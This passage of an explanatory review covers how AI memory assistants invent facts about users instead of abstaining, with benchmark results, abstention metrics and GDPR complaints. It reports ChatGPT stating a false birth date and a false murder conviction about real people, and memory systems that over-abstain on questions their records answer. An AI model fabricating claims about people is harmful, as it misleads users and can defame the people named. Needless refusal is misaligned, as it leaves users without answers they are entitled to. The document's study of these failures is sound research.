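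The Nirvana entry is a population prior stored as a memory. Most people who ask for bands like Nirvana do like Nirvana, but this user might have been choosing music for a friend's party. If the user later asks which bands they like and the assistant answers "Nirvana" from this entry, Ha and colleagues' judge would trace the answer to the entry and label it a stored inference, even though the inference from the request to the user's taste relied on general knowledge of music fans.

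The 9% is only an estimate of how many memories lacked support. It may be too high, because when Dash and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that some memories with low ratings may have come from files the user had uploaded, which GPT-4o had not seen. But the history GPT-4o consulted included earlier memories, so it could also have rated a false memory as well supported because an older false memory said the same thing.

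The study's headline finding, that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said, has the same weakness. The 84% is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories. The share fell to 63% when the researchers compared memories with only the user's messages in the current conversation, and to 47% with only the latest message. They suggest that older memories may influence new ones, which could let a saved guess spread to later memories. But a longer text also matches more words by chance, and the researchers did not separate out memories that began as ChatGPT's own guesses.

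Dash and colleagues also found that 52% of the memories had psychological content, such as desires and beliefs, whether the user had stated it or ChatGPT had inferred it. *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision*, an essay on memory products, wrongly describes all of these as containing inferences about users' psychological states.

The essay also describes a Mem0 user who accumulated 10,134 memories in 32 days. A manual clean-up kept 224 of them, and only 38 of those needed no changes. This is a single case, and memories can be deleted for being trivial or out of date, so these numbers are not an error rate. But they suggest that few users could keep such a store accurate by hand.

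OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT stores memories. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT now writes a continuous prose profile of each user, divided into subjects such as work and hobbies, and updates it in the background. The 2,050 records come from the older design, which stored a list of separate facts, so their error rates may not apply to the new one.

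*AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* reports OpenAI's internal tests of how well ChatGPT uses what it knows about a user. With the new design, recall of facts rose from 41.5% to 82.8%, compliance with preferences from 31.4% to 71.3%, and correct updating of facts that change over time from 9.4% to 75.1%. Better recall should leave fewer gaps for a model to fill with guesses, but these scores do not measure how often it guesses when a gap remains.

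A general hallucination figure does not settle this either. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (May 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the number of hallucinated claims fell by 52.5% from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant when the questions concerned medicine, law, finance or other subjects where mistakes are costly. A model can become more reliable on drug interactions or tax rules without becoming more likely to abstain when it has no information about its user's favourite book.

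### Complaints about invented biographies

In the closest public cases, people asked ChatGPT about a named individual and received false biographical details. noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, has taken two such cases to data protection authorities.

noyb filed its first complaint about ChatGPT in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for this person instead of saying it lacked the information. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. A date of birth is an arbitrary fact of the kind described in Kalai and colleagues' theory, and ChatGPT made the same kind of error about Schrems as DeepSeek-V3 did about Adam Kalai.

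Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data, and that it could block prompts such as those containing his name only by filtering out everything about him. An engineer could have deleted the entry if the date had been kept in a text store.

The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns a far more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb (2025), which reproduces the reply in its complaint, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this was true, and no one had ever accused him of a crime. But ChatGPT correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of sons he had.

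The complaint does not establish where the correct details came from. ChatGPT may have learned something about Holmen in training or guessed correctly. His name is recognisably Norwegian and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model could guess the city from his name alone. Either way, the true details made the false ones more believable. Holmen said in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) that he was most scared that someone could read the story and believe it.

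noyb argues that both outputs breach the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. In Holmen's case it asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. Neither complaint has led to a decision. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that the Schrems case was not for Austria alone, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The list of cases in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still gave its status as pending two years and five months after filing. The Irish commission also took over the Holmen complaint, which noyb listed as pending in November 2026, with no new entry in the log since June 2025.

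The legal outcome is uncertain. Meyerdierks and Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) points out that a regulator must first decide whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data. They think this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

In both cases, ChatGPT guessed about a person instead of abstaining, which is the central fault in parametric intrusion. Holmen was even asking about himself. But the complaints do not describe a failure in a personal memory system. ChatGPT was not answering from a record of what Schrems or Holmen had told it, so it did not ignore a failed search of one.

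The standard for a good answer also differs. "When was Max Schrems born?" is a question about the world, so a model may answer it from training if it learned the date. ChatGPT's fault was getting the date wrong. Guessing Ines's favourite book would be a fault even if the guess were correct.

These differences also affect the remedy. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and noyb reports that it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb adds that the false information may still be in the model, since a search changes what the model reads before it answers but not its weights. A web search can help with questions about named people because other people publish facts about them. It will not find Ines's favourite book if she has never told anyone, so an assistant that finds nothing in her record has no other source to check.

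## Benchmarks that ask questions the memory cannot answer

Benchmark designers write a long history for a fictional user and include questions that the history does not answer, so the only correct response is to abstain. Because they know what each history contains, they can count how often a system invents an answer, which they could not do from product logs or public complaints. Benchmarks differ in what the history contains in place of the answer, which affects where an invented answer is likely to come from.

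### How designers make a question unanswerable

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, set the pattern for later benchmarks. Of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, 446 are adversarial, meaning that the correct response is to decline. The dataset supplies a trap answer for them, a detail from the conversation that seems to answer the question but does not. For instance, if one of two friends had described running a charity race, a question might ask what the other friend learned from running it. LongMemEval has 30 abstention questions among its 500. Under its grading instructions, a reply is accepted if it says that the history gives some other information but not what the question asks for. If Ines had told her assistant her cat's name, a question in this style could ask for her dog's name.

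HaluMem, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 3,467 questions, of which 828 are memory-boundary questions. These ask about details missing from the conversations, to test whether the system will make them up. The conversations are with 20 simulated users who have detailed profiles. One user, Martin Mark, directs a health consultancy's projects in Columbus, and his mother is a nurse. A boundary question could ask which hospital she works in.

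In *ConvoMem Benchmark*, Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) built conversations in which up to three messages discuss the subject of a question without giving the answer. In one item, the user says that John works in marketing and joined the company last March, and the question asks for John's phone number. The benchmark has 14,910 abstention questions, partly because its designers thought earlier benchmarks were too small. They calculate that a category of 30 questions, such as LongMemEval's on preferences, has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points.

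Another design is to ask about someone other than the person described. For *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 100 short essays, each about one invented person, and the researchers attached three questions to each. One essay describes Yuki Tanaka, who refuses shellfish because it gives her hives. One of its questions is "Does Noah Brooks eat shellfish?", and the correct reply is that the assistant has no information about Noah Brooks. About half of the 300 questions name the wrong person.

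The last column of this table is an inference from each design, not something the benchmarks measure.

| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions | What the history contains instead | Likely source of an invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 446 of 1,986 | A trap detail | The conversation |
| LongMemEval | 30 of 500 | Related information | The conversation or the weights |
| HaluMem | 828 of 3,467 | Other facts about the user | The weights or a faulty memory |
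| ConvoMem | 14,910 of 75,336 | Talk around the missing detail | The weights |
| MemFail | About 157 of 300 | The same fact about someone else | The other person's record |

A system that outputs "Noah Brooks avoids shellfish" has mixed up two records rather than answered from world knowledge, so MemFail's questions provide little evidence about parametric intrusion. LoCoMo's trap questions have the same limitation.

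How often a model guesses also depends on what kind of detail is missing. A model asked for John's phone number has no likely guess, because no number is popular in the way that *Atomic Habits* is. A benchmark with questions only about phone numbers and street addresses could therefore show few intrusions, even in a system that guesses freely about books, pets and siblings.

### Recent scores

Chen and colleagues report the share of questions that each system answered correctly, the share it answered with wrong or fabricated information (hallucinated), and the share it left unanswered or incomplete because a memory was missing (omitted). GPT-4o wrote the answers for all six systems, using the memories each system retrieved. HaluMem-Long uses the same questions as HaluMem-Medium but adds irrelevant conversation, which lengthens each user's history from about 160,000 tokens to a million.

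| System | Medium: correct | Hallucinated | Omitted | Long: correct | Hallucinated | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 67.23% | 15.17% | 17.59% | 64.44% | 16.61% | 18.95% |
| Zep | 55.47% | 21.92% | 22.62% | 50.19% | 22.51% | 27.30% |
| Mem0-Graph | 54.66% | 19.28% | 26.06% | 32.44% | 21.82% | 45.74% |
| Supermemory | 54.07% | 22.24% | 23.69% | 53.77% | 22.21% | 24.02% |
| Mem0 | 53.02% | 19.17% | 27.81% | 28.11% | 17.29% | 54.60% |
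| Memobase | 35.33% | 29.97% | 34.71% | 33.60% | 29.46% | 36.96% |

These rates pool all six question types, and only 24% of the questions are boundary questions, so the hallucinated column includes many wrong answers to questions whose answers are in the history. Chen and colleagues add that every system did comparatively well on boundary questions, which they take as a sign that the systems can detect when they lack the information to answer.

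On the longer dataset, Mem0 recorded only 3.23% of the facts it should have, down from 42.91% on the shorter one. The hallucinated share of answers fell by about two points while the omitted share almost doubled, so GPT-4o mostly declined to answer when the store was nearly empty. Mem0-Graph lost slightly more of its facts, and its hallucinated share rose by only two and a half points. This is evidence against the idea that a model with an empty record will usually guess, because filling the gaps from its weights should have raised the hallucinated share steeply. The source of the errors may still have changed, with faulty memories causing most of them on the shorter dataset and the weights causing most of them on the longer one.

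A system with poor memory can also look cautious on HaluMem. One that declined every question would get all the boundary questions right and score 24% correct with no hallucinations. Mem0 scored only slightly higher, 28.11%, on the longer dataset.

Chen and colleagues tested each system with the prompt its developers had published. All of these prompts limit the answer to about six words, and none mentions the option of abstaining. Only the prompts for MemOS and Supermemory allow the use of general world knowledge "to interpret or complete information found within a memory". A difference of a few points between two systems may therefore come from their prompts.

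HaluMem also tests whether memory systems store an assistant's false guesses about the user. In its conversations, the assistant sometimes makes a false but plausible remark about the user, and the user does not respond to it. A good memory system should ignore these remarks rather than store them. On the shorter dataset, Mem0 ignored 56.80% of them and MemOS 44.94%. On the longer dataset, MemOS ignored only 28.85%. Memobase ignored 80.78% on the shorter dataset, but it also recorded only 14.55% of the true facts. HaluMem plants these remarks deliberately, so the rates measure how readily a system stores a false remark, not how often real assistants make one.

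Recent scores on the older benchmarks vary widely. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) tested GPT-4o with either passages copied from the conversations or facts that a language model had extracted from them. On LoCoMo's adversarial questions, GPT-4o abstained 6.5% of the time with the copied passages and 15.0% with the extracted facts. According to An, the copied passages often contain the misleading detail, which the model then states as the answer. The extracted facts leave out more of the conversation, so they more often give the model nothing to state as an answer.

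When Ha and colleagues tested MEMGUARD and A-Mem on LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, both scored several times higher than the memory systems in An's study. The two studies used different answering models and different memory systems, and An's prompt asks for a complete, direct answer without mentioning abstention. A LoCoMo abstention score can therefore depend heavily on the instructions given to the answering model, and scores from separate studies are not comparable.

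On LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions, the copied passages scored 46.7% (14 questions) and the extracted facts scored 43.3% (13). A simpler search over the conversations scored 70.0% (21).

Garg and colleagues report that all four memory systems they tested handled questions about the wrong person well. Errors became more common when the systems retrieved more memories, because more of those memories described other people. In some of these cases, the model said it did not remember the person and then answered from someone else's habits. A grader that checks only whether the model admits ignorance would pass such a reply.

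### What each metric rewards

The grid has five outcomes. When the memory supports an answer, the system can answer correctly (*N*₁), answer wrongly (*N*₂) or abstain unnecessarily (*N*₃). When it does not, the system can answer wrongly (*N*₄) or correctly abstain (*N*₅). Several scores can be calculated from these counts. Abstention recall, which Itai and colleagues call the abstention rate, is the share of unsupported questions that the system declines to answer. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were justified.

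*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect responses in which the model gave a confident wrong answer instead of abstaining. An unjustified abstention counts as incorrect but not as a hallucination.

The table shows these metrics for three assistants on Ines's 100 questions, of which her memory supports 80. The first assistant, described earlier, gives 60 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 12 over-abstentions on the supported questions, and 9 inventions and 11 correct abstentions on the other 20. The second declines every question, and the third answers every question and gets 64 right.

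| Metric | Formula | Ines's assistant | Always abstains | Never abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | *N*₅ / (*N*₄ + *N*₅) | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Abstention precision | *N*₅ / (*N*₃ + *N*₅) | 48% | 20% | Undefined |
| Coverage | (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₄) / all questions | 77% | 0% | 100% |
| Selective accuracy | *N*₁ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₄) | 78% | Undefined | 64% |
| Hallucination rate | (*N*₂ + *N*₄) / (*N*₂ + *N*₃ + *N*₄) | 59% | 0% | 100% |

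An assistant that always abstains has perfect abstention recall and a hallucination rate of zero, but it never answers Ines's questions. This failure shows only in its coverage and abstention precision.

An's results include a real system that comes close to this. It keeps only the last five turns of the conversation and has the worst memory in the study. Yet on LongMemEval it handled 28 of the 30 abstention questions correctly (93.3%), the highest abstention score of any method compared. Over all 500 questions it got 59 right (11.8%), so it correctly answered only 31 of the 470 questions that the history did answer, or about 7%.

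One remedy is to combine the scores on supported and unsupported questions in a harmonic mean, which is zero if either score is zero. For this system the mean is about 12%. Deng reports a score of this kind alongside the separate rates.

The hallucination rate also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how many questions a system wrongly declines. Suppose a system gives 10 confident wrong answers and 30 unjustified abstentions, for a rate of 10/40, or 25%. If better retrieval turns 20 of those abstentions into correct answers, the rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%, even though the system gives the same number of wrong answers as before.

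The hallucination rate can distinguish between systems that are equally accurate. Wang and colleagues simulated a year of consultations for each of 20 patients with chronic diseases and tested the response quality of 12 memory methods, most or all of them using GPT-5.1 to answer. Hallucination rates ranged from 59.9% for ReMem to 92.1% for HippoRAG-v2, although both answered about 34% of questions correctly. If the rates and accuracies come from the same runs, ReMem gave confident wrong answers to about 40 of every 100 questions and HippoRAG-v2 to about 61.

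However, MedMemoryBench has no questions that the record cannot answer. Every question must rest on facts from earlier sessions, so *N*₄ is zero and the rate reduces to *N*₂ / (*N*₂ + *N*₃). The benchmark measures what a model does when a system has lost or failed to use a fact that the patient did mention. A lost fact still leaves the answering model with a gap, so the results are relevant to intrusion, but a wrong answer is a factuality error, not an unverifiability error.

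### Coverage and accuracy when sources conflict

A test with conflicting records shows that coverage and selective accuracy are most useful together. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) gives each simulated person five records of the same 30 days: a long-term profile, a planner, daily self-reports, an objective log and a device log. The records disagree in predictable ways. For example, planners overstate how much people exercise, and devices miss days. For each question, a system must choose one of three or four answers or skip the question.

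The best method was a statistical model that learned how each record distorts the facts by training on other simulated people, whose true behaviour was known. When it had to answer every question, it was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the best language model. When methods could skip questions, the results were as follows:

| System | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
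|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 78.3% | 85.3% | About 67% | About 12% |
| Best language model | 95.4% | 71.0% | About 68% | About 28% |

The last two columns are products of the published figures, and they are approximate because Yang and colleagues average over question types. Both systems answered about two-thirds of all questions correctly. The language model gave more than twice as many wrong answers because it answered most of the questions that the statistical model skipped, which usually added few correct answers.

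Skipping questions lowered the statistical model's overall share of right answers from about 80% to 67%, so it would have answered well over half of the skipped questions correctly. Yang and colleagues chose a threshold that favours precision because they consider a wrong answer worse than an abstention. The comparison favours the statistical model, which had training examples from the same simulation, while the language model worked from a prompt. The language model's decision to skip was also a yes or no, with no score that the researchers could adjust afterwards.

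This test measures caution under conflicting evidence, and every question in it has a correct answer. A language model that rarely skips a question when five records disagree may also rarely abstain when there is no record, but the test doesn't measure that directly.

### When the judge is wrong

Most of these scores rely on a judge model to decide whether a reply is an abstention, and the judge can err in either direction. LoCoMo supplies a trap answer in the place where other questions have a correct one. A judge given the trap answer as its reference tends to mark a matching reply correct, although the reply makes the claim that the question was designed to catch. An therefore withheld the trap answer and asked the judge only whether the reply identified the question as unanswerable.

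An then checked this judge. A person and a separate language model each graded the same 50 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and both agreed with it on all of them. Only 5 of the 50 were abstentions, so this agreement is weak evidence that the judge recognises unusual wordings. An also compared the judge with a program that searched for typical phrases of refusal. The two disagreed on 45 of 892 replies, and 42 of these were refusals that the judge recognised but the program missed because of their wording. The judge counted about 96 abstentions, so phrase matching would have missed more than 40% of them.

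The opposite mistake, scoring a correct abstention as a hallucination, makes a system look worse than it is. Fang and colleagues found this mistake in about a fifth of one system's "hallucination" verdicts on boundary questions. At that rate, a system with 100 such verdicts invented only 80 answers, so the published count is a quarter too high.

The instructions to HaluMem's judge leave some room for this. A reply of "unknown" to an unanswerable question "may be" correct, but any unsupported detail that could alter the conclusion disqualifies a reply. If an assistant told Ines that it had no record of her favourite book but that she seemed to like crime novels, a strict judge could treat the remark about crime novels as invented. Chen and colleagues had people check more than half of the sessions in the shorter dataset and found 95.70% of the questions and memories correct, but this check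 did not cover the judge's verdicts.

Garg and colleagues checked their judge's verdicts against human labels, and the two agreed in 98.4% of 364 classifications. The sample contained no reasoning errors, in which a model has the right memory but still answers wrongly. The agreement rate therefore applies to information lost in storage, summarising or retrieval, but not to mistakes by the answering model.

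### Why these scores do not measure intrusion

Even with a perfect judge, these benchmarks would not show where an invented answer came from. Under HaluMem's instructions, a reply counts as a hallucination whenever the reference answer is "unknown" and the reply states a specific fact, whether that fact came from a faulty memory, one of the assistant's planted remarks or the model's weights. LongMemEval's judge gives only a yes or a no, and Wang and colleagues' hallucination rate includes every confident error.

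MemFail goes further by assigning each error to a stage, as Ha and colleagues do, but the stage does not identify where the answer came from. In one published example, the user has claimed that fortune cookies originated in Los Angeles. The system later retrieves nothing, and the model says that San Francisco is known as their birthplace. Garg and colleagues note that the model answered from prior knowledge, but they classify the error as a storage failure because their categories describe how the memory was lost. In a similar case, the user has claimed that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, and the model's correct denial is also classified as a storage failure. Both questions are about the world, not the user, so neither reply is a parametric intrusion, but the error would still be labelled a storage failure if the model had guessed a user's favourite book.

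Benchmark designers have practical reasons for not separating invented answers by source. A developer who wants fewer of them may not care where they came from, and the source is seldom clear from an answer's text. But the remedies differ, because better extraction removes faulty memories, while a model that guesses from its weights needs training or instructions to abstain. A developer cannot tell from a falling hallucination rate whether extraction or abstention has improved.

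### Controls that could isolate intrusion

The most direct control is to ask the same questions with no memory. Whatever the model then says about the user must come from its weights or from the question. Deng did this with 600 questions, half of them about facts left out of the users' histories. The base model passed 29 of those 300 (9.67%).

The other 90% of replies may include proper abstentions, because Deng scored replies by matching them against expected words, such as "no" or "never mentioned". A reply like "I can't tell from what I have" could fail that test, and An's comparison shows how often phrase matching misses refusals. Deng used the figure as a noise floor, to show how well a model can score without a memory. Measuring intrusion would require sorting the replies themselves into abstentions and claims about the user.

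Yes/no questions can also let a model pass by guessing. If the memory contains no mention of a peanut allergy, the expected answer to "Has this person ever mentioned a peanut allergy?" is "no". Most people have no peanut allergy, so a model that guesses from the population prior may also say "no" and pass, even though the test is meant to detect such guessing. An open question such as "What is this person allergic to?" avoids the problem, because a guess can't be mistaken for an abstention.

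An ran a similar control on 699 of LoCoMo's answerable questions. Without access to any conversation, GPT-4o answered 2.3% correctly. The control was meant to show that correct answers in the main experiment came from the retrieved text, and it does. It doesn't show how often the model guessed, because a wrong guess and an abstention both score zero.

A researcher could isolate intrusion by asking the model every unanswerable question twice, once with the user's memory and once with an empty one. If the model names *Atomic Habits* both times, it did not need the memory to produce the title. If it names a nursing memoir only when it has Ines's record, her job probably influenced the choice. Repeating each question several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

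A user's name can also influence a guess, as Holmen's may have done, and if the name is famous, the model may draw on facts about the famous person. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, whose main work is on training models to abstain, replace real names with placeholders. If the model stops giving an answer once the name is replaced, it was drawing on associations with the name. This control does not detect guesses that are unrelated to the name, such as a bestseller that the model would offer to any user.

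Yang and colleagues include a baseline that ignores all five records and always gives the most common answer among the people in the training data. They use it as a minimum that any real method should beat. The same baseline could also help identify where invented answers come from. If a system's invented answers match the most common answer much more often than its other errors do, the population prior is a likely source.

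A researcher could simulate 200 users who never name a favourite book, then ask the assistant what each user's favourite is. Suppose it invents an answer for 50 of them, and 30 of those answers are among the three titles it names most often when its memory is empty. That would be strong evidence of intrusion. The other 20 could also reflect intrusion. If users who mention crime novels are given the best-known crime novel, the model has taken the genre from memory and the title from its weights. Comparing answers among users who read the same genre would catch these cases, which a single list of bestsellers would miss.

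The comparison works best when the user differs from the average. Wang and colleagues build many of their questions around facts such as allergies and drugs a patient must avoid. These facts may conflict with general medical expectations, so a model cannot succeed on general knowledge alone. If a patient cannot take the usual drug for a condition and the assistant recommends it anyway, the error matches the answer a model would give for patients in general. Counting these matches separately from other hallucinations would give an estimate of how often world knowledge replaces the record.

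## Experiments on where the memory is kept and what is retrieved

Memory systems differ in many ways at once, so a benchmark score rarely shows why one abstains more often than another. Some researchers have run narrower experiments that ask the same questions while changing either the text in the model's prompt or where the user's history is stored, which is either as text or in an adapter's weights.

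### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

If Ines asks which hospital she works at, a search of her memories will probably return the entry saying that she is a nurse on a children's ward. The entry is relevant, but it does not name the hospital. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish relevance from sufficiency. They call a text sufficient for a question if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. A language model can apply this definition because it requires only the question and the text, not the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

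Joren and colleagues gave models questions about public facts, first without documents and then with retrieved ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of the questions without documents and on 52% with them. GPT-4o's abstention rate fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this fall is expected, since many of the documents contained the answer. But when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the models still tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident.

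That would matter for personal memory, because a search can return only irrelevant entries. It would also fit HaluMem's finding that GPT-4o mostly declined to answer once Mem0's store was nearly empty. A model may detect an empty search result more easily than an irrelevant one.

The models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes/no questions. In others, the text supplied one step of the reasoning and the model supplied the rest. Joren and colleagues think most were facts the model had learned in training. They don't count this as a fault, because their ideal system answers whenever the text and its own knowledge together are enough. That standard is reasonable for public facts but poor for a question about Ines's favourite book, since models without any user history answer such questions correctly about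 3% of the time.

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, set a stricter rule by telling models to extract the answer from the retrieved Wikipedia passages and to reply with a fixed code if none of the passages contained it. They tested four small open models, comparing the base version of each, which had only been pretrained, with the instruction-tuned version, which its developer had trained further to follow instructions. The base versions were about 20% more accurate on average, which surprised the researchers because most developers build retrieval systems on instruction-tuned models.

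The base models led partly because they did not follow the instruction to decline when the passages lacked the answer. They seldom gave the required code and often produced the right answer from what they had learned in training, which an accuracy score counts as correct. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 complied more often, but it still gave the code in only 30.23% of cases when its single passage lacked the answer. The base models still led after the researchers removed the instruction, so failure to follow it explains only part of their lead.

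The models usually declined less often when given more passages. On one of the two datasets, the instruction-tuned Llama 3, used without its standard chat format, declined 45.16% of unanswerable questions with five passages and 13.46% with eight. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that extra passages bring in more distracting material, or that a long input outweighs the instruction. They used models with at most 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit on one graphics card, so the rates themselves are weak evidence of how often current assistants decline.

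In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on personal questions from the HaluMem benchmark, including boundary questions, which ask about details the user never gave. They supplied the same users' histories in different forms. On the shorter dataset, where the whole history fits in the prompt, the model handled 46.6% of boundary questions correctly with the raw conversations and 72.6% with a list of facts extracted from them. On the longer dataset, it handled 70.5% correctly with as much of the extracted list as would fit and 89.1% with only the five closest entries. The model abstained more reliably when it had less text to read, which agrees with the 2024 results.

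The results were very different on LoCoMo's adversarial questions, where the same model scored between 2.5% and 4.7% with all three kinds of text. Shortening the text does not help if it still contains the misleading detail.

Fang and colleagues also replaced the extracted list with the benchmark's own list of correct facts, which removes any errors made when the system writes its memories. The model still failed 23.0% of the boundary questions, compared with 29.5% with the extracted list, so correct records eliminated only about a fifth of the failures. This is hard to reconcile with the error tracing by Ha and colleagues, which placed 97.7% of unverifiability errors at the writing stage. The two lists differ in length, and some failures are probably mistakes by the judge model. Even so, a model that answers a boundary question from a correct list has either read too much into a true fact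 or supplied the answer from its weights, and both errors occur when it composes the answer.

### The same history as text and as an adapter

Deng compared supplying a user's history as text with storing it in model weights. For each of fifty simulated users, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered six questions about facts in the history (presence probes) and six about facts left out of it (absence probes). In one condition, the model received the five passages of the history closest to the question and was instructed to say that the subject had not come up if the passages were irrelevant. In two others, it received no text and relied on an adapter trained on the user's history, with an instruction to abstain in only one of them. In the fourth, it had no access to the history.

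Each percentage in the table is the share of 300 probes that the model passed. The harmonic mean combines presence and absence. The paper gives two sets of results for the adapter's recall, so both appear here.

| Condition | Presence (main table) | Presence (appendix) | Absence | Harmonic mean (main table) | Harmonic mean (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5% | 5% |
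| Retrieval, told to abstain | 35.3% | 35.3% | 99.0% | 52% | 52% |
| Adapter | 73.7% | 56.3% | 8.7% | 16% | 15% |
| Adapter, told to abstain | 70.7% | 42.0% | 53.3% | 61% | 47% |

With retrieval, the model failed only three of the 300 absence probes. With the adapter alone, it failed 274, about as many as with no memory. Deng attributes these failures to the adapter's training, which reduced error almost to zero on questions that had answers but included no questions it should decline.

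In the introduction, Deng emphasises retrieval's 90-point advantage over the plain adapter, but only retrieval had the instruction in that comparison. When both have an instruction, the advantage is 45.7 points, so the instruction accounts for about half of the original difference.

Even the second comparison is not exactly matched. Under the retrieval instruction, the model judges whether passages it can read are relevant. Under the adapter instruction, it must assess its own memory to judge whether it is unsure that the user ever discussed the subject. Both instructions also supply the sentence to use when declining. Since Deng scored replies by matching expected words, some of the improvement may come from that wording.

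The experiment has no condition with retrieval but without the instruction to abstain, so it can't show how much of the 99.0% comes from the retrieved text and how much from the instruction. For a developer, that is probably the most useful thing to know.

With retrieval, the model passed barely a third of the presence probes. According to the paper's appendix, each history was only about 3,000 characters long, or roughly 750 tokens, and the passages were 256 tokens each. If that is right, five passages would have covered the whole history, and the model's prompt would have contained the answer nearly every time. Many of the failures would then be over-abstentions or misreadings by a small model, though Deng does not separate the two. Retrieval's results partly resemble those of an assistant that always abstains.

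The two sets of adapter figures have the same absence scores but lead to different conclusions about which arrangement is better overall. In the main table, the adapter with the instruction has the highest harmonic mean and loses only 3 points of recall when told to abstain. In the appendix, it loses 14 points and falls below retrieval. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The lower set seems somewhat more likely to be right, because the introduction uses the lower figure for the plain adapter, and a later experiment, in which Deng disables some of the adapter's layers, also starts from a recall of 42.0%.

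Deng repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B. Retrieval passed 96.7% of absence probes and the plain adapter 3.0%, much as before. But the instruction helped the adapter far less this time, raising its score to only about 18%. Retrieval's lead when both systems had the instruction therefore grew from 45.7 to 79.0 points, while its lead over the adapter without the instruction hardly changed (90.3 to 93.7). The abstract's claim that the adapter's disadvantage widens on Llama is true only when both systems have the instruction.

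Deng suggests that Llama's heavier training after pretraining made it harder to get its adapters to abstain, but presents this as an interpretation that the experiment did not test. The models also differ in size, pretraining data and how they split text into tokens.

All these probes use invented users with very short histories. The paper's one test on real people had adapters predict the star ratings in those people's product reviews, and it included no questions about absent facts. A real store built up over months would hold many entries loosely related to any question, making it harder for a model to detect that none was relevant. The results of Fang and colleagues fit this expectation. Text retrieval handled 89.1% of boundary questions on histories of about a million tokens, but almost none of LoCoMo's trap questions.

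### Adapters that learned to decline

An adapter can do better on absence questions than Deng's did. Fang and colleagues trained theirs on three kinds of example about each user: reworded questions about recorded facts, false statements to correct, and questions about unrecorded details to decline. They compared two ways of using these examples.

Plain fine-tuning trains the adapter to reproduce prepared answers. In the other method, on-policy self-distillation, the model with the adapter answers a question without seeing any memories. The base model, with the user's recent memories in its prompt, then computes the probability of each word in that answer, and training moves the adapter towards those probabilities. The model with the adapter thereby learns to behave as though the memories were in its prompt.

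The main test used 1,438 questions about eight simulated users from HaluMem's longer dataset. Qwen3.5-9B answered the questions in every condition, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The row for all answerable questions is calculated from the published categories.

| Question category (number) | Retrieved text | Extracted facts in prompt | Raw dialogue in prompt | Plain adapter | Distilled adapter |
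|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recall (311) | 33.8% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 9.0% | 54.3% |
| Conflict with a recorded fact (304) | 58.6% | 69.7% | 71.1% | 53.3% | 76.0% |
| Facts that changed (94) | 26.6% | 18.1% | 18.1% | 3.2% | 29.8% |
| Several steps of reasoning (79) | 10.1% | 16.5% | 17.7% | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| Generalisation and application (311) | 22.5% | 35.4% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| All answerable questions (1,099) | 35% | 46% | 46% | 21% | 53% |
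| Boundary (339) | 89.1% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 88.8% | 81.7% |
| Overall (1,438) | 47.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% | 36.9% | 59.9% |

The distilled adapter did best in every category except boundary questions, and it beat retrieval overall for each of the eight users. The plain adapter was almost as good as retrieval at declining boundary questions, but it answered only 9.0% of the simplest questions about facts the user had given.

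Both scores have the same cause. The plain adapter had learned to decline but had kept few of the facts, so it declined many questions it should have answered. The paper's appendix supports this explanation. An adapter of apparently the same type was tested on a larger set that repeats the questions in later sessions, and 30.6% of its answers were missing or incomplete. Declining a boundary question counts as correct, so those omissions must have come almost entirely from questions that had an answer. The distilled adapter's omission rate in the main test was 7.1%.

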